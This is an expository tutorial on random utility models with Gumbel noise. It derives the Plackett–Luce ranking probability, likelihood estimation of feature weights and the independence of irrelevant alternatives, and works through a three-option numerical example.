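# Random utility models with Gumbel noise: learning feature weights from full rankings

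## Options, features and random utility

A random utility model is a statistical model of how people choose among options or rank them. Each option has a utility, a number that measures how attractive it is to a person, and part of that number is random. The person chooses the option with the highest utility, or ranks the options from highest utility to lowest. Economists have used these models to study how travellers choose between car and bus, and psychologists have used them to study how judges compare samples of handwriting.

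Two further assumptions let an analyst learn what people value from how they rank options. The non-random part of utility is a weighted sum of the option's measured features, and the random part follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Together, these assumptions give every complete ranking a probability with a simple formula, so the analyst can estimate the weights from collected rankings.

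### The utility equation

An option can be anything that a person might rank, such as a car, a school or a piece of text. The analyst describes option i by a list of numbers, its feature vector xᵢ. For a car these might be price, range and top speed. Its utility is

Uᵢ = β·xᵢ + εᵢ

Here β is the list of feature weights, and β·xᵢ, the option's systematic utility, is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The last term, εᵢ, is random noise, drawn independently for each option. We know the features and need to estimate the weights.

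The exponential of an option's systematic utility, exp(β·x), is called its worth and is often easier to work with than the utility itself. One extra unit of a feature multiplies an option's worth by the exponential of that feature's weight.

The running example has three options, A, B and C, and two features. The feature weights are ln 2 (about 0.69) and −ln 2, so each unit of the first feature doubles an option's worth and each unit of the second halves it.

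| Option | Features | Systematic utility | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 | 4 |
| B | (2, 1) | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Without noise, everyone would rank A first, B second and C last. Suppose one person's noise draws are 0.2 for A, 1.5 for B and −0.3 for C. Their utilities are then 1.59, 2.19 and −0.3, so they rank B above A.

The manual entry for *cmrologit*, Stata's command for fitting the model, includes an example with data from Inge de Wolf, who asked Dutch personnel managers to choose and rank the six most suitable of twenty fictitious job applicants. For research posts, the fitted weights were 3.14 for good grades, 2.91 for a year of work experience and 0.81 for experience on the board of a club or society. A year's experience therefore counted for nearly as much as good grades, and board experience for about a quarter as much, though these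 figures are rough because the fit used only eight rankings.

Utility must be linear in the weights, but the features themselves can be nonlinear, such as the logarithm of a price or the product of two other features. The basic model assumes that everyone shares the same weights. A variable that is constant across the options in a ranking cannot change their order on its own. For example, the size of a manager's firm adds the same amount to every applicant's utility. It can matter only in combination with a feature of the applicants, such as when managers at large firms give less weight to grades.

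### What the noise stands for

The noise has two standard interpretations. In the first, a person's own judgement fluctuates. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) started from the observation that the same observer, shown the same pair of stimuli on different occasions, gives different answers. In the second, each person knows exactly what they want, but the analyst lacks information. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the work behind that year's economics prize, attributes this second view to McFadden. The noise then stands for features that the analyst did not measure and for differences in taste between people who look alike in the data.

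A model of one person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a model of a population of people with fixed but differing utility functions who choose once each, as McFadden (1976) pointed out in *Quantal Choice Analysis*. The equivalence depends on each person in the population choosing only once. If the same people rank the same options a second time, fluctuating judgement predicts that many of the rankings will change, while fixed tastes predict that they will not.

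Thurstone had already extended his analysis from one observer to a group, and thought this safe for practical purposes unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of what it was judging. The same concern applies to the modern model, because if half the population loves a feature and the other half hates it, a single shared weight near zero describes neither half.

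Independence is the other strong assumption. Thurstone considered two ways it could fail when a judge compares two handwriting samples. A generous mood could make both look better, or an unusually fine sample could make the other look worse. The generous mood is harmless if it raises every option equally, because the order stays the same. Contrast effects are not harmless, nor are unmeasured features that some of the options share. *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review of the empirical research, concluded that noise is unlikely to be independent of systematic utility, or to have the same variance across people, times and places. The assumptions on ε are therefore best treated as an approximation whose error has to be checked in each application.

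### Why the scale of the noise is fixed

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change any ranking. It is therefore impossible to tell from rankings alone whether the weights and the noise are both large or both small. The usual solution, described in Lurkin's course slides *Binary choice*, is to fix the scale parameter of the noise at 1, so that the weights are measured relative to the noise scale.

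An estimated weight is thus the ratio of a feature's effect on utility to the size of the noise. If the noise were twice as large and tastes were the same, every estimated weight would be half as large. As the noise approaches zero, the weights grow without limit, and the probability that the option with the highest systematic utility is ranked first approaches one.

This makes weights hard to compare between groups. In the personnel data, the weight on good grades was 2.85 for research posts and about 0.47 for management trainees. According to Stata, comparing them is meaningful only if the omitted attributes matter equally for both kinds of job. Ratios of weights within a group are safer to compare because the scale cancels. If only the noise differed between the two jobs, all the weights would shrink by the same factor. But from research posts to management trainees, the weight on grades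 fell to about a sixth and the weight on a year's experience to about two fifths. With 29 rankings in the whole data set, that difference could still be due to chance.

### The Gumbel distribution

With its scale at 1 and its peak at zero, Gumbel noise falls below a value z with probability

F(z) = exp(−exp(−z))

The standard Gumbel distribution has a mean of about 0.577 (Euler's constant) and a variance of π²/6, or about 1.64. The nonzero mean doesn't affect the ranking because it adds the same amount to every option's utility. The distribution is skewed to the right, with about 5 in 100 draws above 3 but only about 2 in a billion below −3. The noise therefore occasionally raises a mediocre option's utility by a large amount, but almost never lowers a good option's utility by as much.

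Thurstone used normal noise. In the simplest of his five cases, where the noise is independent across specimens and has equal variance, the distance between two specimens on the scale, in standard deviations of the noise, is √2 times the normal deviate of the proportion preferring the first. A handwriting sample preferred in 76 of 100 comparisons with another lies almost exactly one standard deviation above it.

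Gumbel and normal noise are hard to tell apart from choices between two options. With Gumbel noise, A beats B with probability 0.67 and C with probability 0.80; with normal noise of the same variance, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.78. The course notes *Binary Choice* quote the econometrician Kenneth Train as saying that the Gumbel assumption has slightly fatter tails than the normal, and so allows for "slightly more aberrant behavior", but is otherwise nearly the same.

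Lurkin gives a theoretical reason for choosing Gumbel noise. The maximum of many independent random quantities approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, so it would suit noise that arose as the largest of many unobserved influences, such as mood, past experience and measurement error. It is not obvious why only the largest influence should count. If the influences added up, the normal distribution would be the natural choice. Stata's manual attributes the choice of Gumbel noise mostly to computational convenience. With normal noise, the probability of a choice among three or more options has no simple formula, and in 1976 McFadden judged a flexible normal model, in which the weights also varied between people, impractical beyond four options. Simulation methods have since eased that problem but require more computing.

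The direction of the skew also matters. The Gumbel distribution's other name, "type I extreme value", can refer to the version for the largest of many draws, given above, or to its mirror image for the smallest. A case study, *Logit models*, fitted both and found that they are different models. They are the same with only two options, because the choice then depends only on the difference between the two noise terms, which is symmetric.

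### From pairs to likelihood

A person prefers A to B when the difference in noise, ε_B − ε_A, is smaller than A's lead in systematic utility. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution, whose distribution function is 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Putting A's lead in place of t gives

P(A over B) = worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B)

which for the running example is 4/(4 + 2), or two thirds. This is the Bradley–Terry model for paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

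The pair formula is enough to show how to learn weights from data. Suppose 90 people compare A with B and 60 prefer A. The two options differ only in the second feature, so the probability p of preferring A depends only on the second weight. Each possible value of that weight gives a value of p, and the probability of the 90 recorded answers is then p⁶⁰(1 − p)³⁰. The likelihood is this probability as a function of the unknown weight, with the data held fixed.

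Maximum likelihood estimation picks the weight that makes the likelihood largest. At a weight of zero, p is one half. At −ln 2, p is two thirds, and the recorded answers are about 160 times as probable as at zero. At −ln 4, they are less probable than at −ln 2. The maximum is exactly at −ln 2, where the model's p matches the observed share. In practice, analysts maximise the logarithm of the likelihood, which peaks at the same weight and turns long products into sums.

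These 90 answers contain no information about the first weight, because A and B have the same amount of the first feature. Comparing A with C would determine only the difference between the two weights, because those options differ in both features. A full ranking of all three options covers every pair. The order A, B, C shows that A beat both B and C and that B beat C, whereas a first choice of A leaves the order of B and C unknown. Three options can be ranked in 6 ways and ten options in more than 3.6 million, while a first choice among ten has only ten possible outcomes.

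Rankings can give more precise estimates of the weights than first choices alone. Stata's manual fits nearly the same model to the eight rankings for research posts and to only the first choices from them. The standard error of the weight on good grades, a measure of its likely sampling error, was 0.45 with the rankings and 1.11 with the first choices. The added precision is real only if people order their lower choices by the same weights and with the same care as their first.

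### Origins and names

Thurstone's specimens had positions on a scale but no features. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived choice probabilities proportional to worth from an axiom about choice, without mentioning random utilities. Block and Marschak (1959) proved in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* that every model of Luce's kind can be represented as a random utility model, but they did not specify the noise distribution. A. Marley showed that Gumbel noise gives Luce's formula, a result that Luce and Patrick Suppes reported in 1965. According to *Logit* (2009), a chapter of Train's textbook, McFadden proved the converse, that the formula requires Gumbel noise.

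McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, which circulated as a working paper in 1972 and was published in 1974, also made utility depend on measured features of the options, such as travel time and cost. An analyst who has estimated the feature weights can compute the worth of an option that nobody has yet ranked from its features, which is impossible when a separate worth is estimated for each option.

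These models dealt with a single choice. In 1975 Robin Plackett derived the corresponding probability for a whole ranking, as the product of the probabilities of choosing each option in turn from those still unranked. In 1981 Steven Beggs, Scott Cardell and Jerry Hausman applied the version with features to full rankings in a study of demand for electric cars.

The model has several names because several fields arrived at it separately. Statisticians and computer scientists call it Plackett–Luce, economists call it the rank-ordered logit, and marketing researchers call it the exploded logit or, sometimes, choice-based conjoint analysis. The plain Plackett–Luce model gives every option its own free worth parameter. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a special case of the rank-ordered logit in which the systematic utility is the logarithm of the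 worth, so "Plackett–Luce model with features" is a fair name for the general version. When the data record only first choices, the same model is the multinomial or conditional logit. The similarly named ordered logit is a different model, for answers on a graded scale such as poor, fair and good.

The noise's Gumbel distribution is also called type I extreme value and, in older papers, double exponential. In 1976 McFadden called it Weibull, which now usually refers to a different distribution.

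## How Gumbel noise turns a ranking into a probability

The pair formula gives an option's chance of beating another as its share of their combined worth. The probability of a full ranking is a product of similar shares. The first is the top option's share of the total worth, the second is the next option's share of the worth left after the top option is removed, and so on down the list. In the running example, where A, B and C have worths 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21.

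The rule needs a proof because a person in the model draws each utility only once. If A has come first, the utilities of B and C are no longer ordinary Gumbel draws, since both must be lower than A's. *Thurstonian Boltzmann Machines* (2014), a machine-learning paper, goes directly from the probability of a first choice to the probabilities of the later ones. This step is correct for Gumbel noise but not for normal noise, so it must depend on a special property of the Gumbel distribution.

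### The best of several options

Write wᵢ for the worth of option i, exp(β·xᵢ). The option's utility is below a value u when its noise is below u − β·xᵢ. Putting this into the Gumbel distribution function gives

P(Uᵢ ≤ u) = exp(−wᵢ exp(−u))

The highest utility in the set is below u only if every utility is. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the worths in the exponents add up to the total worth W:

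P(highest utility ≤ u) = exp(−W exp(−u))

This is the same expression with W in place of wᵢ. The highest utility therefore also has a Gumbel distribution, with its peak at log W. In the running example, W is 7, so the peak is at about 1.95. At u = 2, the utilities of A, B and C fall below u with probabilities 0.582, 0.763 and 0.873. Their product is 0.388, which matches exp(−7 exp(−2)).

The next step is to find which option has the highest utility. It uses the density of Uᵢ, the derivative of its distribution function, which measures how likely the utility is to fall very close to u. Here the density is wᵢ exp(−u) exp(−wᵢ exp(−u)). For option i to come first with utility u, all the others must fall below u, which happens with probability exp(−(W − wᵢ) exp(−u)). Multiplying the two and rearranging gives

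(wᵢ/W) × [W exp(−u) exp(−W exp(−u))]

The part in square brackets is the density of the highest utility, so it integrates to 1 over all values of u. What remains is the probability that option i comes first:

P(i first) = wᵢ/W

A, B and C come first with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. *A\* Sampling* (Maddison, Tarlow and Minka, 2014) gives the same calculation line by line and calls the result well known.

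The rearranged expression also implies that which option wins is independent of the winning utility, because the share wᵢ/W does not contain u and the part in brackets does not contain i. In the running example, the winning utility averages log 7 + 0.577, or about 2.52, regardless of which option wins. The winner's noise averages only 1.14 when A comes first, but 2.52 when C does, because C's systematic utility is zero.

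### The order of the remaining options

Suppose that A comes first with utility a. This implies only that the utilities of B and C are both below a. The two draws are still independent under this condition.

The ceiling lowers both utilities on average without changing the odds between them. To see this, repeat the calculation for B and C alone, whose worths add up to 3. The density for B being the higher of the two, at utility u, is

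(2/3) × [3 exp(−u) exp(−3 exp(−u))]

The part in brackets integrates to 1 if u has no ceiling, but to exp(−3 exp(−a)) if u runs only up to a. This is also the probability that B and C both lie below a, so we divide by it to get the conditional probability, and the two factors cancel. B therefore beats C with probability 2/3 whatever the value of a, just as it would if A had never been in the set.

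The same cancellation works with any number of options and at every later place in the ranking. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) prove the general result by induction in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*. They assume the formula holds for the first k − 1 places, then add the k-th. The remaining utilities must be lower than the one in place k − 1, but this limit doesn't affect each option's probability of coming next, because the winner is independent of the winning utility.

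### The formula for m options

Number the options in the order in which a person ranks them, so that option 1 is the best and option m the worst. The probability of the ranking is

P(1, 2, …, m) = ∏ₖ exp(β·xₖ) / [exp(β·xₖ) + exp(β·xₖ₊₁) + … + exp(β·xₘ)]

where the product runs from k = 1 to k = m − 1. Each factor is one stage, the choice of the next-best option from those still unranked. The last option has no rivals left, so it needs no stage of its own. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, give the formula in this form, with features and weights, as the standard version of the Plackett–Luce model.

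A lottery works in the same way. A hat holds four tickets for A, two for B and one for C. The option on the first ticket drawn takes first place, and its remaining tickets come out of the hat before the next draw.

The probability of any one ranking of ten options is the product of only nine fractions. The derivation doesn't require systematic utility to be a weighted sum. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes a version of the model that replaces the weighted sum with a flexible function learned from the data.

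### The six rankings of the example

| Ranking | First stage | Second stage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 | 2/3 | 8/21 ≈ 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 | 1/3 | 4/21 ≈ 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 | 4/5 | 8/35 ≈ 0.229 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 | 1/5 | 2/35 ≈ 0.057 |
| C, A, B | 1/7 | 4/6 | 2/21 ≈ 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 | 2/6 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 |

The six probabilities sum to 1, and *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, proves that this holds for any number of options. Each ranking's probability is the probability of its top option times the probability of the ranking of the remaining options. If the ranking probabilities for the remaining options sum to 1, then all the rankings with the same top option add up to the probability of that option coming first. Those probabilities also sum to 1 across the options, so the result extends from one option to two, then three, and so on.

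The order of decreasing worth, A, B, C, is the most probable, but about 62% of rankings would still differ from it. It is the most probable because it has the smallest denominators. If the last option gets a stage too, with a factor of 1, the numerators multiply to 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 in all six rankings, so only the denominators differ. Ranking the options by worth removes the largest worths first and keeps every denominator as small as it can be. *Low-variance Black-box Gradient Estimates for the Plackett-Luce Distribution* (Gadetsky, Struminsky and colleagues, 2019) instead explains the result by saying that this order makes every factor of the product as large as possible. That is not quite right, because the second factor is 2/3 for A, B, C and 4/5 for B, A, C.

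### Rankings as orders of arrival

A second derivation replaces utilities with waiting times. Define an option's waiting time as T = exp(−U). A high utility means a short wait, so ranking the options from highest to lowest utility is the same as listing them in order of arrival. The probability that option i has not arrived by time t is

P(Tᵢ > t) = P(Uᵢ < −log t) = exp(−wᵢt)

This is an exponential distribution whose rate is the option's worth. If time is measured in hours, A arrives after 15 minutes on average, B after 30 minutes and C after an hour. In the earlier example, the person's utilities of 1.59, 2.19 and −0.3 correspond to waiting times of about 12, 7 and 81 minutes, which again give the ranking B, A, C.

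In any very short interval, each remaining option arrives with probability proportional to its rate, so the next arrival is option i with probability equal to its share of the remaining options' total rate. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, uses this argument to prove the first-choice formula, which he credits to Eric Holman and Marley. He writes Gumbel noise as minus the logarithm of a standard exponential variable, so the option with the highest utility has the shortest wait.

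The rest of the ranking follows because exponential waiting times have no memory. If an option has not arrived by time s, the probability that it takes at least t longer is

exp(−w(s + t)) / exp(−ws) = exp(−wt)

which is the same as at the start. Suppose A arrives first, after five minutes. From then on, B still has an average wait of 30 minutes and C of an hour, so B arrives next with probability 2/3. *Leveraging Recursive Gumbel-Max Trick for Approximate Inference in Combinatorial Spaces* (2021) states the general rule: subtract the first arrival time from all the others, and what remains is a set of independent exponential waiting times with unchanged rates. Applying it after each arrival produces the ranking formula.

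The waiting times are a mathematical device and don't represent how long a person takes to decide. They do connect the ranking model to the Cox proportional hazards model, a well-known method in medical statistics for studying survival times. *Scalable Bayesian nonparametric regression via a Plackett-Luce model for conditional ranks* (2015) points out that the ranking formula has the same form as the Cox model's partial likelihood. The patients still alive at a given moment correspond to the options still unranked.

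### One draw of utilities or a series of choices

The formula describes two ways of producing a ranking. In the first, a person draws one noise term for each option and sorts the options by utility. In the second, the person draws noise, picks the best option, then draws new noise for the remaining options and picks again. The stage probabilities multiply in the second procedure because each stage is a new first choice with independent noise. They also multiply in the first, because knowing that the remaining options have lower utility than the earlier winners does not change the probabilities of their order.

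With Gumbel noise, the two procedures give every ranking the same probability, so we cannot tell from rankings whether people use one fixed set of impressions or judge the remaining options anew each time. This holds only if the weights and the amount of noise are the same at every stage. Neither procedure describes a person who gets tired and orders the last few options carelessly.

The equivalence also means that simulating the model takes little computation. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) notes that the same set of noisy utilities can be used for all the successive choices. To produce a ranking, a program draws a random number v between 0 and 1 for each option, computes β·x − log(−log v) and sorts the results.

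### Why normal noise gives no product

With normal noise, the ceiling matters. Suppose again that A has come first, and give the noise the same variance as Gumbel noise. If A's utility is very high, the ceiling hardly touches B and C, and B beats C with probability 0.65, as in a direct comparison. If A's utility is very low, B and C both lie just beneath the ceiling and their odds are closer to even. The chance that B comes second thus depends on A's utility, which nobody observes. The only way to remove it is to average over its possible values, which takes an integral:

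P(A, B, C) = ∫ f(a − v_A) [ ∫ f(b − v_B) F(b − v_C) db ] da

Here v is systematic utility, and f and F are the density and distribution function of the noise. The outer integral covers every value of a, and the inner one values of b below a. The expression also holds for Gumbel noise, in which case both integrals can be solved exactly and the result is a product of two fractions. With normal noise, the integrals have no general solution in simple functions.

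Numerical calculation for the running example shows how much this matters:

| Ranking | Gumbel noise | Normal noise, one draw | Normal noise, fresh choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.353 | 0.367 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.212 | 0.199 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.212 | 0.230 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.084 | 0.066 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.084 | 0.090 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.049 |

With normal noise, drawing utilities once produces a different distribution of rankings from drawing them again at each stage, though no probability differs by more than two percentage points. With a single draw of normal noise, the rankings A, C, B and B, A, C are equally probable, because the normal distribution is symmetric and the three systematic utilities are evenly spaced. Gumbel noise is skewed and makes B, A, C the more probable of the two.

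The integral gains a dimension with each added option, since a ranking of m options involves m − 1 differences in utility. Nair, Astroza and colleagues (2017), in *An Application of a Rank Ordered Probit Modeling Approach*, call the Gumbel model the only known model of utility maximisation that splits into independent successive choices. They nonetheless used normal noise to study how 1,365 adults around Seattle ranked four ways of using self-driving cars, because normal noise can be correlated across options. For instance, a person who dislikes riding without a driver may value several of the four options less. To compute the integral, Nair and colleagues used recent analytic approximations.

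### Rankings that leave something out

People often rank only their favourites. The Dutch personnel managers ranked six of twenty applicants and left the other fourteen unordered. Each such partial ranking is compatible with about 87 billion full rankings, one for every order of the fourteen, and its probability is the sum of theirs. This sum equals the product of the first six stage probabilities, because all the full rankings share those stages and the probabilities of the possible orders of the other fourteen sum to 1.

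The probability of a top-l ranking is therefore the product of the probabilities of its first l stages. The denominators must include the options that the person did not rank. For the managers, the first denominator is the sum of twenty worths and the sixth is the sum of fifteen. In the running example, the two rankings that start with A have probabilities 8/21 and 4/21, which add up to 4/7, the probability of choosing A first.

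Sometimes the data show which options a person put on top but not in what order. The probability of that top group is then the sum of the probabilities of every possible order of its members. *Mult-DPO* uses the arrival times to shorten this sum from l! terms to 2ˡ for a top group of l options. For ten options, that is 1,024 terms instead of about 3.6 million. In the running example, A and B occupy the top two places with probability 8/21 + 8/35 = 64/105, or about 0.61.

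An option's chance of being in the top group is not proportional to its worth. A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1, but their probabilities of reaching the top two are 0.90, 0.71 and 0.39, which are proportionally much closer together. Kool and colleagues point to the extreme case, in which the group is the whole set and every option is certain to be in it.

A ranking may also cover only some of the options. To find the probability that A ranks above C, wherever B comes, add the three rankings in which it does:

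8/21 + 4/21 + 8/35 = 4/5

This equals 4/(4 + 1), the pair formula with B left out, because removing B from the list does not change when A and C arrive. The same holds for larger subsets. According to *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020), summing the probabilities of all full rankings compatible with a subset ranking gives the ranking formula applied to the subset alone.

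An analyst therefore doesn't need to know how a ranking of a subset was produced. Li and colleagues distinguish a person who sees only the subset from one who ranks every option, after which the options outside the subset are removed. Under the Plackett–Luce model, both cases give the same probabilities. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026), which applies the model to contests between algorithms, relies on this to drop weak algorithms partway through without changing what the remaining ratings mean. Whether the other options actually leave people's preferences unchanged is a separate question, about the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

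The subset rule fails when the ranking determines which options the analyst sees. Suppose a website records only each person's top two options, in order. A and C appear together only in the rankings A, C, B and C, A, B, which have probabilities 4/21 and 2/21. Among these records A beats C two times in three, although the true rate is four in five. A was likely to come first anyway, but C needs a favorable noise draw to reach the top two, so the records over-represent C's favorable draws.

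*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) works through a similar case with worths of 14, 5 and 1. The strongest option beats the weakest with 93% probability, but it ranks ahead in only 76% of the top-two records that contain both. Treating these records as ordinary pairwise comparisons would therefore understate the differences between the options. The top-l formula avoids this error because it keeps the unranked option in the denominators.

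### The probability of many rankings

Suppose that N people each give a ranking, and that their noise draws are independent. The probability of all the rankings together is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

log L(β) = Σₙ Σₖ [ β·xₙₖ − log( exp(β·xₙₖ) + exp(β·xₙ,ₖ₊₁) + … ) ]

Here xₙₖ contains the features of the option that person n ranked k-th. The inner sum runs over the stages of that person's ranking, and the dots stand for all the options the person had not yet ranked, including any that stayed unranked. The option sets can differ between people, so one person can rank three options and another can rank the best six of twenty. The full sum is the log-likelihood of the feature weights. *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)* (2025), a study of how diseases progress, uses the same sum with a free parameter for each item in place of β·x.

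A full ranking of m options contributes the same terms to the sum as m − 1 separate first choices, each from a smaller set than the one before, which is why the model is called the "exploded logit". The independence assumption is less plausible when the same people rank several sets. Someone with an unusual taste for speed will show it in every ranking, so multiplying the probabilities treats repeated evidence about one person as if it came from several people.

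For the ranking A, B, C in the running example, the log-probability simplifies to

−log(1 + exp(β₂) + exp(β₂ − β₁)) − log(1 + exp(−β₁))

The first term is the probability of choosing A from A, B and C, and the second is the probability of choosing B over C. B and C differ only in the first feature, so the second term depends only on β₁.

Suppose two people rank the items A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. If both weights are zero, all six orders are equally likely and the log-likelihood is 3 log(1/6), or about −5.38. The log-likelihood at the true weights, ln 2 and −ln 2, is 2 log(8/21) + log(8/35), or about −3.41. The three rankings are about seven times as probable under the true weights as under weights of zero.

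## What the Gumbel assumption implies about choice

At each stage of the ranking formula, the odds of choosing one remaining option over another equal the ratio of their worths. In the running example, A is twice as likely as B to come first whether or not C is in the set. This property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is the main thing Gumbel noise implies about behaviour, and the best-known objection to the model is based on it.

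### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's axiom of 1959 connects choices from a set S with choices from a smaller set T inside it. For any option a in T,

P(a from S) = P(a from T) × P(the choice from S is in T)

We can thus treat a person as first narrowing the set to T and then choosing within it. In the running example, the person chooses A or B with probability 6/7, and chooses A over B with probability 2/3. The product is 4/7, the probability of choosing A from all three.

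If no choice probability is zero, Luce's choice axiom is equivalent to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) sets out. Luce proved that the axiom holds exactly when each option can be assigned a positive worth such that its probability of being chosen equals its share of the total worth of the available options.

Each stage of the ranking formula is a share of this kind, so the axiom holds at every stage. If options i and j are both unranked, they have the same denominator, which cancels:

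P(i next) / P(j next) = wᵢ/wⱼ = exp(β·(xᵢ − xⱼ))

The odds of choosing one option over another depend only on how their features differ. For example, if B is twice as likely as C to be ranked first, then B is also twice as likely as C to be ranked second once A has been ranked first.

IIA does not apply to how often items take a given place overall. Across all six rankings, B comes second with probability 3/7 and C with probability 26/105, which gives odds of about 1.7 instead of 2, the ratio of their worths. The odds are lower because B has already come first more often than C.

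IIA makes it easy to forecast the effect of a new option. If an option D with a worth of 1 joins the set, the total worth rises from 7 to 8, and A, B and C each lose an eighth of their first choices. The forecast is wrong if D competes mainly with one of them.

### Which noise satisfies the axiom

Yellott (1977) asked whether any noise other than Gumbel leads to Luce's axiom. He considered models in which each option's noise is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the options' utility distributions differ only in location. The answer depends on how many options people choose from.

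When choices are only between pairs, other noise distributions besides the Gumbel satisfy the axiom. It then requires only that the difference between two noise draws be logistic, which is also true of the Gumbel distribution's mirror image. Yellott used an example by the statistician R. G. Laha to show that a third distribution, unrelated to these two, also gives logistic differences. Its formula takes up at least a page, and Yellott didn't expect anyone to base a theory of choice on it.

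With three options, if the axiom holds for choices from all three and from each pair, whatever their systematic utilities, the noise must be Gumbel, and only its location and scale remain free. A choice among three options depends on two differences, ε_B − ε_A and ε_C − ε_A, which share the draw ε_A. Their joint distribution contains more information about the noise than the distribution of a single difference.

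Yellott's proof uses characteristic functions, which break a distribution down into waves. Pairwise choices determine each wave's strength but not its phase (where its peaks lie). Choices among three options also determine the phases, provided that the characteristic function is never zero, which is true for the Gumbel distribution. The argument can fail without this condition. In *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models*, Yellott (1978) constructed two different noise distributions that give the same choice probabilities in every experiment with three options.

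The mirror-image Gumbel shows what changes when a third option arrives. In the running example it gives the same pairwise probabilities as the usual version, but different first choices from the full set:

| First choice | Gumbel noise | Mirror-image Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.571 | 0.610 |
| B | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.143 | 0.105 |

With the mirror-image noise, the odds of A over C are 4 to 1 in a direct comparison and 5.8 to 1 when B is also present. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) points out that this noise violates IIA even though its terms are independent and identically distributed. Economists have often attributed IIA to that assumption. The two models' predictions differ more as the number of options grows.

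Yellott's theorem requires the noise terms to be independent. If a person's mood adds the same random amount to every option's utility, the noise terms are correlated and need not be Gumbel, but the probability of every ranking stays the same. Yellott concluded that without independence, the noise distribution cannot be recovered from choices. *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* (De Palma and Kilani, 2023) gives a family of correlated Gumbel utilities that produce exactly Luce's probabilities.

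The theorem also assumes that utilities differ only in location. The exponential waiting times used to derive the ranking formula give the same rankings as Gumbel utilities, but their scale differs from option to option. A violation of IIA is therefore evidence against the combination of independent Gumbel noise and shared weights, but it does not show which assumption is wrong.

Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone models for ranking*, proved that if two noise distributions give the same choice probabilities for every subset of the options, they also give the same ranking probabilities. Full rankings therefore cannot distinguish noise distributions that a complete set of choice experiments cannot distinguish, even though four options have 24 possible rankings and only four possible first choices. Rankings do help to estimate the weights.

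### Copying every option equally

Yellott's 1977 paper also derives Gumbel noise from a weaker premise than Luce's axiom. Suppose a person may take one drink from a table with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If only the type of drink matters, the probability of taking coffee should stay the same when the table instead holds ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk. Yellott called this invariance under uniform expansion of the choice set. He proved that, among models with independent and identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise have this property for every set of options and every number of copies.

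In these models each cup gets its own noise draw, so the probability of taking coffee depends on the best of the ten cups. For the choice probabilities to stay the same, taking the largest of several draws may shift the noise distribution up but must not change its shape.

Gumbel noise meets this condition because the largest of k Gumbel draws is again Gumbel, shifted up by log k. Every drink gains the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. In the running example, ten copies of each option have total worths of 40, 20 and 10, and A's share is still 4/7.

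Taking the largest of several normal draws changes the shape of the noise distribution, and the largest of ten varies less than a single draw. With normal noise of the same variance as the Gumbel, A beats B 65% of the time with one copy of each and about 75% of the time with ten copies of each. A is the better option, and it wins still more often as the number of copies grows.

The premise is weaker than Luce's axiom because it doesn't cover cases where only one option is copied. But it implies Gumbel noise only if identical cups receive separate noise draws. A person who sees that the cups are identical might judge coffee once and apply that judgement to all ten. The probability of taking coffee would then stay constant under any noise distribution. So the premise is a good reason to choose Gumbel noise only if you already accept independent noise for identical options.

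### Ranking from the bottom

The ranking formula builds a ranking from the top. Some people may instead pick the worst option first, then the worst of the rest. In the natural mirror image of the model, they pick each option as worst with probability proportional to 1/worth. In the running example, 1/worth is 1/4, 1/2 and 1 for A, B and C, so the probabilities of being picked as worst are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

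Pairwise preferences stay the same, since C is still worse than A with probability 4/5, but the ranking probabilities change. For the ranking A, C, B, the person first names B worst with probability 2/7, then names C worst from A and C with probability 4/5. This gives the ranking a probability of 8/35, or 0.229, whereas the best-first formula gives 4/21, or 0.190.

| Ranking, best to worst | Built from the top | Built from the bottom |
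|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.229 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The ranking A, B, C has the same probability in both columns, and so does its reverse, only because B's worth squared equals A's worth times C's. Without that equality, the probabilities of these two rankings would also differ between the columns.

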